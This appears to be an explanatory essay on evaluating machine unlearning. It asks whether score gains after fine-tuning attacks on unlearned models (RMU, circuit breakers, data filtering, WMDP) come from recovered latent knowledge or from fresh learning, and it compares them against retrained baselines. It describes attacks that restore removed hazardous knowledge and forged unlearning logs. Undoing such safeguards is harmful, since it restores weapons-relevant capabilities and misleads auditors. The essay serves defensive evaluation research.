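# Separating recovery of latent knowledge from fresh learning in fine-tuning attacks

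## What a rise in score after fine-tuning can mean

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released language model, meant to restore or add a capability that its developer removed or withheld. Researchers run such attacks on models that are supposed to lack some hazardous knowledge, such as how to make viruses more transmissible, and then count how many questions on the subject the model answers correctly. The count often goes up, but it is harder to tell from the increase what the model knew before the attack. The model may have regained facts that it still stored, learned facts from the attack itself, or merely had practice with the test.

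### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute the probability that each possible token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, a modest scale by commercial standards. Facts from the text end up spread across the weights rather than stored in a list from which a developer could delete one.

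Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text and can change all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less compute, leaves the original weights as they are. Where a layer has a large matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and the layer then computes with $W + BA$.

Whether fine-tuning recovers latent knowledge or teaches it afresh, the attacker needs the weights, some text and fairly ordinary hardware. The heaviest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran, on 305 million tokens of biology text, took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and do the same, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access is in a better position, though some of these companies let customers fine-tune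 models on their servers, and customers can misuse that service.

### Filtering and unlearning

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the data before pretraining or by intervening afterward. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms. In a milder version, used for the last phase of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The strict version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A model trained from scratch without the target data is a never-trained model, though the term is slightly inaccurate when an automatic filter removed the data, because filters miss some documents. A developer who finds a new hazard after training also has to pretrain again to filter it out.

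To produce an unlearned model, a developer takes a base model, trained on all the data, and alters its weights so that it no longer shows the target knowledge. The developer uses a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay. In practice, developers work with samples that stand in for both. Three unlearning methods recur in the experiments on fine-tuning attacks.

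Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so that the hazardous text becomes less probable instead of more. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set to protect the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

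where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives plain gradient ascent.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to push the activations for every token of hazardous text, at one chosen layer, towards a single large random vector, while keeping the activations for harmless text close to their old values. If all the hazardous text reached that vector, the later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous question, so the model would have to answer them all the same way, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains.

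Circuit breaking does not use the random target. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA matrices to make the model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original model's, while keeping its activations on harmless text the same. They aimed to stop harmful output of any kind; O'Brien and colleagues later used the method specifically to suppress biological knowledge.

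All of these methods can lower a score, but none is guaranteed by design to erase facts. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which changes weights in only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Deeb and Roger offer a strict criterion for removal, which applies to facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed such a fact if the resulting weights would not have been predictably different had the other year been the true answer. Formally, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, meaning that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ carry no information about the answer $Y$. If the weights do carry information about the answer but the model does not show it under ordinary questioning, the model has latent knowledge.

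### The WMDP benchmark

Most of the experiments measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because its makers screened out sensitive material and asked instead about precursors to, neighbors of and components of dangerous knowledge. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows to do so.

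Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before RMU and 31.2% after it, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, RMU also damaged knowledge that isn't hazardous. On MMLU's own virology questions, the model fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance.

The rise in score can depend on how the model's answer is measured. One biology question asks which animal was used to model chronic renal insufficiency in a study, and offers pigs, goats, rats and mice. The standard procedure shows the question with its lettered options and takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model makes most probable. Another procedure leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities of the answers' text. A stricter test has the model write an answer freely. Feng, Xu and colleagues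 (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attacked unlearned models by fine-tuning and scored them in the first two ways. When scored by letter, the models tended to return to the base model's accuracy, which on its own would have looked like full recovery. When scored on the answer text, they did not recover in the same way, least of all those unlearned by negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent.

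### Three sources of a rise

Suppose, then, that an unlearned model scores near 25%, and that after an attack it scores 60%.

The attack may have restored access to facts that were still in the weights. In that case, unlearning had kept the model from producing the answers, either by scrambling its activations or by training it not to output such text, and fine-tuning reversed this. This can happen even if the fine-tuning data contains none of the answers.

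A rise in score may also mean that the attack taught the model new facts. This is fresh learning, in which the model acquires information from the attack's data that it did not hold before. For example, fine-tuning on virology papers teaches a model virology. Enough hazardous text will teach the subject to any capable model, even one that did not encounter it in pretraining. Li and colleagues make the same point against data filtering, arguing that an adversary can use fine-tuning to add back what the developer left out.

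The remaining possibility is that the model has learned the test's format. Training on a few hundred multiple-choice questions makes a model better at replying with a letter. It may also teach the model shortcuts, such as preferring the longest option, that earn points without any knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning on hazardous questions in the test's format can restore access to old facts, teach new ones and give practice with the format all at once, and the final score reflects all three effects combined.

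Li and colleagues used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget corpus until the loss levelled off. The score recovered, and they rightly concluded that RMU does not protect a model whose weights are public. But the corpus consisted of passages about offensive hacking, chosen for their closeness to the test's topics, and they don't report giving a never-trained model the same fine-tuning. Their result therefore leaves open how much of the recovered score came from knowledge that was already in the weights before fine-tuning.

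The other result comes from Łucki and colleagues, as recounted by Feng and colleagues. An RMU model that scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions reached 62.4%, a gain of roughly 400 questions, after fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set. The base model had scored 64.4%. Five samples from outside the forget set can hardly have contained that many answers, so fresh learning is a poor explanation. Practice with the form could account for some of the gain, but it would be a strange coincidence for such a gain to stop just short of the base model's score. Most of the facts were very probably still in the model before fine-tuning.

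Intuition works well enough at these extremes, but the common case lies between them, with a few hundred or a few thousand examples on the hazardous subject. Deeb and Roger see this case as the main weakness of older evaluations, which counted the training steps or samples a model needed to regain its score. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a given number of steps is small enough to mean that the facts were hidden or large enough to mean that the model learned them anew. The obvious baseline is a model that was never trained on those facts, put under the same attack. Ideally, this model is produced by exact unlearning, which repeats the original training without the forget set.

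Other ways of examining a model's internals do not replace such experiments. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, on their RMU models, and the probes scored barely above chance. They took this as a sign that RMU did not merely mask the knowledge. As Deeb and Roger reply, a probe can find only what is present in the activations when the model processes the question, and facts can be stored in the weights without appearing in those activations.

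### Who needs to tell them apart

This distinction matters most directly to a developer choosing between unlearning methods. If the rise comes from stored facts, the method failed to remove them, and a better one might succeed. If it comes from fresh learning, the method may have done everything unlearning can do, since even a model that had never seen the data would have learned as much. The developer's remaining options are then measures other than unlearning, such as making the model harder to train or not publishing the weights. Confusing the two cases leads a developer to discard a sound method or keep tuning one that only hides knowledge. Feng and colleagues think current evaluations overstate the success of unlearning in some cases and understate it in others.

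Untried attacks are the main difficulty for an evaluator who wants to argue that a model lacks a capability. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for a prompt that would break their unlearned model. The model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, while the same search broke the base model in fewer than 50. Deeb and Roger report that other researchers later got hazardous information out of RMU models with hand-written prompts. A failed attack is weak evidence as long as the facts may still be in the weights. If the facts are gone, every attack that supplies no information of its own must fail, including untried ones, except for what the model can guess from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also undo safeguards, so stored facts can come back by accident.

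Someone who cares only about the final risk sometimes does not need to know whether the model recovered latent knowledge or learned it during fine-tuning. If the weights are public, the likely attackers already have the hazardous text and a known budget, and a tester has run an attack at least as strong as theirs, then the score after that attack is the relevant figure.

The source of the rise matters again if any of these conditions changes. An attacker who doesn't have the text can't use it to teach the model new facts, but can still recover facts the model has stored. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can screen customers' data for hazardous material. This helps against fresh learning, but not against recovery if harmless data are enough to bring the old facts back. A tester who has to extrapolate from a small attack to a larger one needs to know whether the rise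 in the small attack came from recovery or fresh learning.

An attacker who does have the text may not need fine-tuning. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered hazardous biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking impaired that ability, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with such passages. They add that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the model's contribution to the danger is probably limited in such cases.

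## Retraining without the data as the reference point

The practice of judging a model against one that never had the data began in research on privacy. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" for making a learning system forget particular data and whatever it has derived from them. A user might want this for privacy, or the operator of an anomaly detector might want it after an attacker has added false samples to the training data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, faced this problem when one of them received an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and the researchers had to stop using their data. Deleting the records was easy, but scientists had already trained thousands of models on Biobank data,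 and nobody had defined what it would take for such a model to be free of one person's record.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Ginart and colleagues answered that the model should look as though its developer had trained it without the record. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model and the data and returns an altered model. Unlearning is exact if

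$$U(A(D), D, F) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F),$$

where $D \setminus F$ is the data minus the forget set and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Ginart and colleagues wrote this for a single record. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave an equivalent definition in which the forget set can contain one item or many.

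The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The algorithm draws small batches of data in random order, and parallel processors finish their work in an order that varies between runs, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. For unlearning to be exact, any given set of weights must be as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining, but the unlearned weights need not match those of any particular rerun.

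Rerunning the original training without the forget set produces a retrained model, which trivially meets this standard. Ginart and colleagues point out that every learning algorithm allows this, so the difficulty is the amount of computation required. For k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups, they found exact methods that were on average more than a hundred times faster than retraining from scratch. No comparable shortcut exists for a language model trained in the usual way.

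Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) introduced a version in which the two probabilities of arriving at any given model, by removing a sample or by never training on it, must have a ratio close to one. A looser form has two parameters, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it in full. Write $\theta_u$ for the unlearned weights and $\theta_r$ for the retrained weights. Then, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

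$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ exchanged. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how far a probability can shift in proportion, while $\delta$ allows a small further shift of any kind. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Strictly, the reference can be any algorithm that uses only the retain set. It could, for example, retrain the model and then run the unlearning procedure on it with an empty forget set, so that both models bear whatever marks the procedure itself leaves.

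A developer can claim such a guarantee only with a proof about the unlearning algorithm. Most of the known proofs assume a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, but the loss of a large neural network is not convex. Gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breaking have no such proofs and fall under what Feng and colleagues call heuristic unlearning.

### Why equal models relearn equally

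The definition of exact unlearning determines what fine-tuning should do, even though it does not mention fine-tuning. An attack takes a model's weights and returns new ones, and a test takes weights and returns a score. Running the attack and then the test is therefore a single function $s(\theta, \omega)$, where $\theta$ is the starting weights and $\omega$ is the attack's random choices, such as the order of the fine-tuning examples.

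Suppose we want the probability of a score of at least 60%. Hold $\omega$ fixed for the moment. Some starting weights will lead to such a score and others won't, so the outcome corresponds to a set of starting weights. If unlearning was exact, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ have the same distribution and fall into that set with the same probability. This is true for every value of $\omega$, and $\omega$ does not depend on which of the two models the attacker received, so it remains true on average:

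$$\Pr[s(\theta_u, \omega) \ge 0.6] = \Pr[s(\theta_r, \omega) \ge 0.6].$$

The argument holds for figures other than 60% and for any kind of attack or test. It holds even if the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set itself. The attacker can also try many learning rates and keep the best, as long as "the same attack" means the same search rather than the same final setting. The argument does assume that the attacker has only the final weights. Someone who also had the base model could compare the two, but would have little need for an attack.

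Experiments in this field use two quantities to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the target data. A relearning curve plots a model's score on the target knowledge against the amount of fine-tuning. Excess recovery is the unlearned model's score after an attack minus the retrained model's score after the same attack. Under exact unlearning, the two models have the same average relearning curve, and the average excess recovery is zero for every attack. A high score after fine-tuning is not evidence of latent knowledge if the retrained model scores as high after the same fine-tuning.

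For approximate unlearning, the same steps give an inequality. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose that an attack has a 5% chance of bringing a retrained model above some dangerous score. The chance for the unlearned model is at most

$$e^{0.1} \times 0.05 + 0.01 \approx 0.065,$$

or about 6.5%. The exchanged inequality gives a lower limit of about 3.6%. Average scores obey a similar bound, so if the attack brings retrained models to 40% on average, it can bring unlearned models to at most about 45%. Such a guarantee weakens fast as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the upper bound on the 5% outcome already exceeds 100% and so excludes nothing.

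The inequality can also be used to catch a false claim. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside a pool of data batches, trained a model on a random half of the pool plus the remaining data, made it unlearn that half, and tried to guess from the unlearned model which batches it had been trained on. If the guesses are right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ permits, the true $\varepsilon$ must be larger. In tests on images and on Shakespeare's text, the methods with proofs gave very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. For methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 would allow an outcome to be about $10^{21}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

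That result counts heavily against any claim that these methods approximate retraining, but it does not show that the models still store what was in the batches. Gradient ascent can make a text less probable than it would be under a model that never saw it, and this alone could reveal that the text was in the training data. Deeb and Roger similarly object that such membership tests measure whether an item was in the training data, while the concern about misuse is whether the model knows the fact. A comparison with retraining points towards latent knowledge only when the unlearned model recovers more than the retrained one. An unlearned model that recovers less also fails to match retraining exactly, but for some other reason.

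Exact unlearning therefore requires equal relearning, but equal relearning under one attack doesn't establish exact unlearning. A weak attack, with only a few steps at a tiny learning rate, will leave both models near chance whatever they store. Stronger attacks can also miss stored knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so fine-tuning on some facts might not bring back the others even though the weights still hold them. If the two models gave equal results under every possible attack and test, their distributions would have to be equal, but nobody can run every attack. Excess recovery shows, apart from sampling error, that unlearning was not exact, while finding none shows only that the attack used did not reveal a difference.

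### Facts that a retrained model can infer

Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal, zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer $Y$, does not mention retraining. For the unguessable facts that it covers, the two standards agree. A retrained model's weights depend only on the retain set and on chance, and if neither has any connection with the answer, the weights can't have one either. In symbols,

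$$I(A(D \setminus F), Y) \le I(D \setminus F, Y),$$

so a retrained model has exactly as much opportunity to know the answer as the retained data give it.

The standards conflict when the retained data contain some information about the removed facts. Suppose a developer removes every document that states the founding year of the World Health Organization but keeps an article about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model retrained on the remaining data could work out 1948. It has never seen the forget set, so unlearning was as exact as it can be, but it fails Deeb and Roger's criterion as written because its weights carry information about the answer. Deeb and Roger avoid the conflict by restricting the criterion to unguessable facts. Much hazardous knowledge is at least partly guessable, since a model with a good grasp of ordinary biology can often work out an answer or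 at least eliminate some of the options.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data therefore contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include personal photographs, some of which show him. The model produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted for one.

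A model can also satisfy an independence criterion without resembling a retrained model. For example, a model with all its weights set to zero has zero mutual information with every answer, but it is useless. The criterion therefore needs a second condition to keep the model useful. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) adds one and proves that a criterion of this kind, combined with control over the model's usefulness, implies approximate unlearning. This approach is practical because a tester can check statistical independence without the retrained model, which is usually unavailable.

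In a fine-tuning attack, an unlearned model should be compared with a model retrained without the forget set, not with a score of zero or the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Suppose an attack raises the retrained model's score on hazardous questions from 35% to 48% and the unlearned model's score from 25% to 49%. The unlearned model gained 24 points, but its excess recovery is one point, the difference between the two models' scores after the attack. Its score before the attack was misleading because it was below the 35% that a model without the data would get. A developer may still find 48% unacceptable. In that case the forget set was too small for the purpose, and applying a better unlearning algorithm to the same set would not help.

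### Difficulties with the reference

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues against identifying unlearning by the weights it produces. Each training step moves the weights by an average over a batch of data, and two quite different batches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest developer can therefore take the log of the original training run and replace each batch that contained the unwanted item with another that would have moved the weights in the same way. The altered log is a plausible record of training without the item, and it ends at the weights the developer already had. The paper calls this forging and demonstrates it with standard models and datasets. If unlearning is defined as having weights that training without the item could have produced, the developer can claim to have unlearned the item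 without changing the weights.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model is unlearned depends only on the algorithm that produced it, so an auditor has to examine how the developer obtained the weights. This is right about single sets of weights, but it weakens the comparison of distributions less than it may seem. The forger picks batches to reach weights that the unwanted item helped determine. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949, the original weights would have differed, and the forger would have picked other batches. Ordinary retraining draws its batches without reference to the forget set, so it passes on nothing from that set. Thudi and colleagues add that a developer could adjust how often each batch comes up until the forged runs have the same distribution as the originals. However, that adjustment would also depend on the forget set.

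The objection therefore matters most to an outside evaluator who receives a model's weights and a claim about them. Researchers who trained both models know which data went into each, so they can use the comparison without a proof. The evaluator can find evidence against the claim by attacking the model, but cannot prove from any attack result how the weights were produced.

It is harder to decide what "without the data" means. Exact unlearning requires a list of items to leave out, which is natural when a Biobank participant withdraws but much less so when the target is a whole topic. Bogen and colleagues, who doubt that retraining deserves to be called the "gold standard", observe that removal works on discrete pieces of data, while a model also learns patterns spread over many of them. A developer can leave out a file with the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But high-school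 chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and leaving out all of that chemistry would remove far more than intended.

Each choice of boundary for the forget set produces a different retrained model, and so a different reference point. If the forget set is narrow, the retrained model keeps much related knowledge and relearns quickly, so almost any unlearned model seems to show little excess recovery. If the forget set is broad, the retrained model relearns slowly, and an unlearned model may show excess recovery only because it kept some ordinary chemistry that the broad filter would have removed. Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions, so a figure for excess recovery means little unless the experimenter also states what data the retrained model did not see. Bogen and colleagues regard such boundaries as difficult and sometimes arbitrary. That seems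 fair for "hazardous biology" as a whole, but less so for specific facts whose documents a researcher can trace.

Random variation between training runs is another difficulty, though a more tractable one. A single retrained model is one draw from the distribution in the definition, and so is a single unlearned model. Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same dataset may respond quite differently to the same prompt. Suppose that scores after an attack vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between one unlearned and one retrained model then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so an excess recovery of 4 points would be unremarkable. With five models of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.9 points. Repeating only the fine-tuning attack takes little compute, but it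 does not reduce the variation between training runs because every repeat starts from the same two models.

Experimenters can reduce the noise by giving both training runs the same initial weights and data order, except that the retraining run skips the forget set. Some randomness remains. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues uses a definition of this sort, in which the guarantee must hold for each choice of initial weights and data order.

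### Deployed models have no retrained twin

This reference is almost always missing for the models that people use. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter a pretraining dataset and run pretraining again, given the size of such datasets, and Bogen and colleagues add that a developer who retrains from scratch loses all the earlier training. A developer who had paid for a retrained model could also release it and would have no use for the unlearned version. Outsiders rarely have the training data and code to retrain the model themselves, let alone the computing power.

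Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make exact unlearning faster. Their method splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. On small tasks, this was two to five times faster than full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and reduced accuracy by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model shrank that drop to about 2 points, but this doesn't help when the data to be deleted were used in pretraining. Developers must also adopt the method before training begins, and as Bogen and colleagues note, they cannot apply it to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

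Filtering before pretraining leaves the opposite gap, because the released model is the filtered one and the missing model is the one trained on all the data. OpenAI reported excluding hazardous data from the training of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and the Arc Institute reported the same for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Neither appears to have published an otherwise identical model trained with those data included. A tester who fine-tunes the released model on hazardous material can measure how much its score rises, but not how much the filter lowered the starting score or how much more fine-tuning it made necessary. The rise also doesn't show whether the filter missed some documents.

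Researchers who want to compare matching models trained with and without the data have to train both deliberately, which in practice means using smaller models, such as the filtered and unfiltered pairs of O'Brien and colleagues. An easier option is to fine-tune an existing model on invented facts and then make it unlearn them. The model from before fine-tuning serves as the reference, so no second model has to be trained. However, Deeb and Roger found that the unlearning method gradient difference resisted their attack much better on facts learned through fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. A method that matches this reference may therefore still fail on the pretraining knowledge that developers want to remove.

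## Comparing relearning curves with models that never saw the data

When an attacker trains a model on the hazardous text itself, recovery and fresh learning can both raise its score. Researchers often summarise such an attack by its relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps or tokens the model needs to regain its old performance. Deeb and Roger objected that this number means little without a baseline.

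In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Llama-2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. It scored 77% lower than the original Llama-2 on "Familiarity", a GPT-4 rating of how well a model completes Harry Potter passages. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model nearly matched the original's score from before fine-tuning. However, a model that had never seen Harry Potter would also learn names and places from 8,000 sentences, and a high Familiarity rating depends on producing such terms. Lynch and colleagues had no such model for comparison, and one would be hard to find among large models trained on web text.

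Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, supplied the missing baseline at a small scale. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of 3.7 billion tokens. One model trained on the full dataset, another on a version without the biology articles (the "weak" filter), and a third on a version that also excluded medicine, chemistry and earth science (the "strict" filter). They also tested a model unlearned with RMU. They then fine-tuned the filtered and unlearned models on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the biology tokens each needed to predict biology articles as well as the model trained on the full dataset.

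The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered one 92 million. Without this comparison, the RMU model's retraining could easily be mistaken for teaching the subject afresh, because 13 million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred novels. But it was less than a sixth of what either filtered model needed. The filtered models' figures are about the size one would expect for real learning, since they are more than 60% of the roughly 137 million tokens in Wikipedia's biology articles.

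### Excess recovery and its index

A difference in relearning time is the horizontal distance between two relearning curves, and excess recovery is the vertical distance. Let $U$, $N$ and $B$ be the scores of the unlearned, never-trained and base models after the same attack. Excess recovery is $U - N$, and dividing it by the base model's lead gives an index:

$$R = \frac{U - N}{B - N}.$$

The index is 0 under exact unlearning, apart from random variation. It is 1 if unlearning only hid the knowledge and the attack uncovered all of it, because the unlearned model then does as well as the base model.

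Suppose an attack leaves the unlearned model at 60%, the never-trained model at 40% and the base model at 66%. Excess recovery is 20 points, and dividing it by the base model's 26-point lead over the never-trained model gives an index of about 0.77. The unlearned model has regained about three-quarters of the advantage the base model got from seeing the data.

A positive $U - N$ is evidence that something from the target data survived in the weights, but not necessarily the answers to the test questions. For example, unlearning may have destroyed the facts about a virus but left the vocabulary and concepts of virology intact. Such a model would relearn the facts from the attack's text faster than a model that had never seen the vocabulary, and this faster learning would count as excess recovery. The 77% figure therefore does not show that 77% of the facts were still in the weights.

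The index also depends on when the experimenter reads it. The following invented figures continue the example:

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned ($U$) | Never-trained ($N$) | Base ($B$) | $U - N$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30 | 64 | −5 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 57 | 68 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 69 | 71 | 1 | 0.50 |

By 10,000 steps the attack has taught the subject to all three models, and both the numerator and the denominator of the index have shrunk to almost nothing. The standard deviation of 4.2 points in $U - N$ from the earlier example of variation between training runs amounts to about 0.16 on the index at 100 steps, but about 2.1 at 10,000 steps. A reading of 0.50 at 10,000 steps is therefore compatible with both complete removal and no removal. An experimenter who reports only the end of a long attack leaves out the part of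 the curve that could have distinguished recovery from learning.

Some studies instead report a model's gain over its own starting score, which exaggerates recovery if unlearning pushed that score below the never-trained model's. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that such gains are hard to interpret when starting accuracies differ, so it also compares checkpoints of two unlearning methods that had nearly identical accuracy before the attack. A model can also gain little for reasons other than removal of the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some recovered little because unlearning had badly damaged their general behaviour, while an RMU model regained an average of 27 points on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

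### Models with the same outputs and different weights

In most experiments, the unlearned and never-trained models behave differently even before the attack, which complicates the comparison. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed this complication in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a base model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The never-trained model, which they call the oracle, saw only the English. They then trained the base model further to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two nearly agreed and the base model behaved, in ordinary use, like a model that did not know Korean.

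Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The imitating model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle. Both models had started from nearly the same outputs and received the same text, so the difference must come from the imitating model's weights, which still held traces of the first billion tokens of Korean. A second experiment gave the same result in models with 300 million weights, with multiplication and division as the target and addition and subtraction as the skills to keep.

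In the Korean experiment, the oracle had only half as much training as the base model, which might make it slower to learn anything. Lee and colleagues also trained a model from random weights to imitate the oracle on the same mixture of English and Korean. That model had gone through as much text as the base model, half of it Korean, but had only the oracle's poor predictions to learn from. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Its slowness can be explained by the absence of the base model's weights, but not by the amount of training.

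This suggested an unlearning method. Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean or multiplication in the base model with a standard method such as gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt (which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards uniform guessing). They then trained a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The fresh models relearned far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases their curves came close to the oracle's. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the suppressed model was already a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction compared with 80% for the MaxEnt model.

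A variant called UNDO requires less computation. It starts from a copy of the suppressed model with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise. Lee and colleagues score it with an index that runs in the opposite direction from $R$. The index is 0 if the new model relearns as much as the plain suppressed model and 1 if it relearns as little as the oracle. It equals $1 - R$ if the suppressed model returns all the way to the base model's score. Stronger noise moved the index closer to 1 but required more computation to repair the model afterward. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining.

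They also tested UNDO on WMDP, using Google's pretrained Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but there was no version of Gemma trained without the hazardous data, so the curves can rank the methods but can't show how close any of them came to removing the knowledge. Experiments on broad skills, such as a language or an arithmetic operation, may also show little about whether a particular fact about a pathogen survives.

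Shilov and colleagues instead decided before training where biology should be stored. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. In the Wikipedia model, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer's feed-forward part. Text labelled as biology can change only those weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. The resulting model was trained on all the biology articles but needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, the same as the strictly filtered model, so its excess recovery by this measure was about zero. The model was somewhat worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning, so they also attacked filtered models whose training they had stopped early at the same general loss (prediction error). In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model's curve converged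 with that of the equivalent weakly filtered model.

### Filtered and circuit-broken models at 6.9 billion weights

The largest of these comparisons comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained models with the architecture of Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialised text. Filtering left less text to train on, so the filtered models repeated a little of what remained to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, a filtered model might relearn slowly just because it had trained on less text.

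O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. Their weak filter, which used a classifier to restore harmless documents in that phase, removed 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents with others that contained suspect terms but had passed the classifier, so that the model would see a similar amount of science. They trained the base model only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, then used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments.

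O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the base model, with and without latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model against it. In the notation above, the circuit-broken models are $U$, the filtered models are $N$ and the unfiltered model is $B$. The study compared these models to find out which defence was stronger, but the same set can also be used to study where the recovered points came from.

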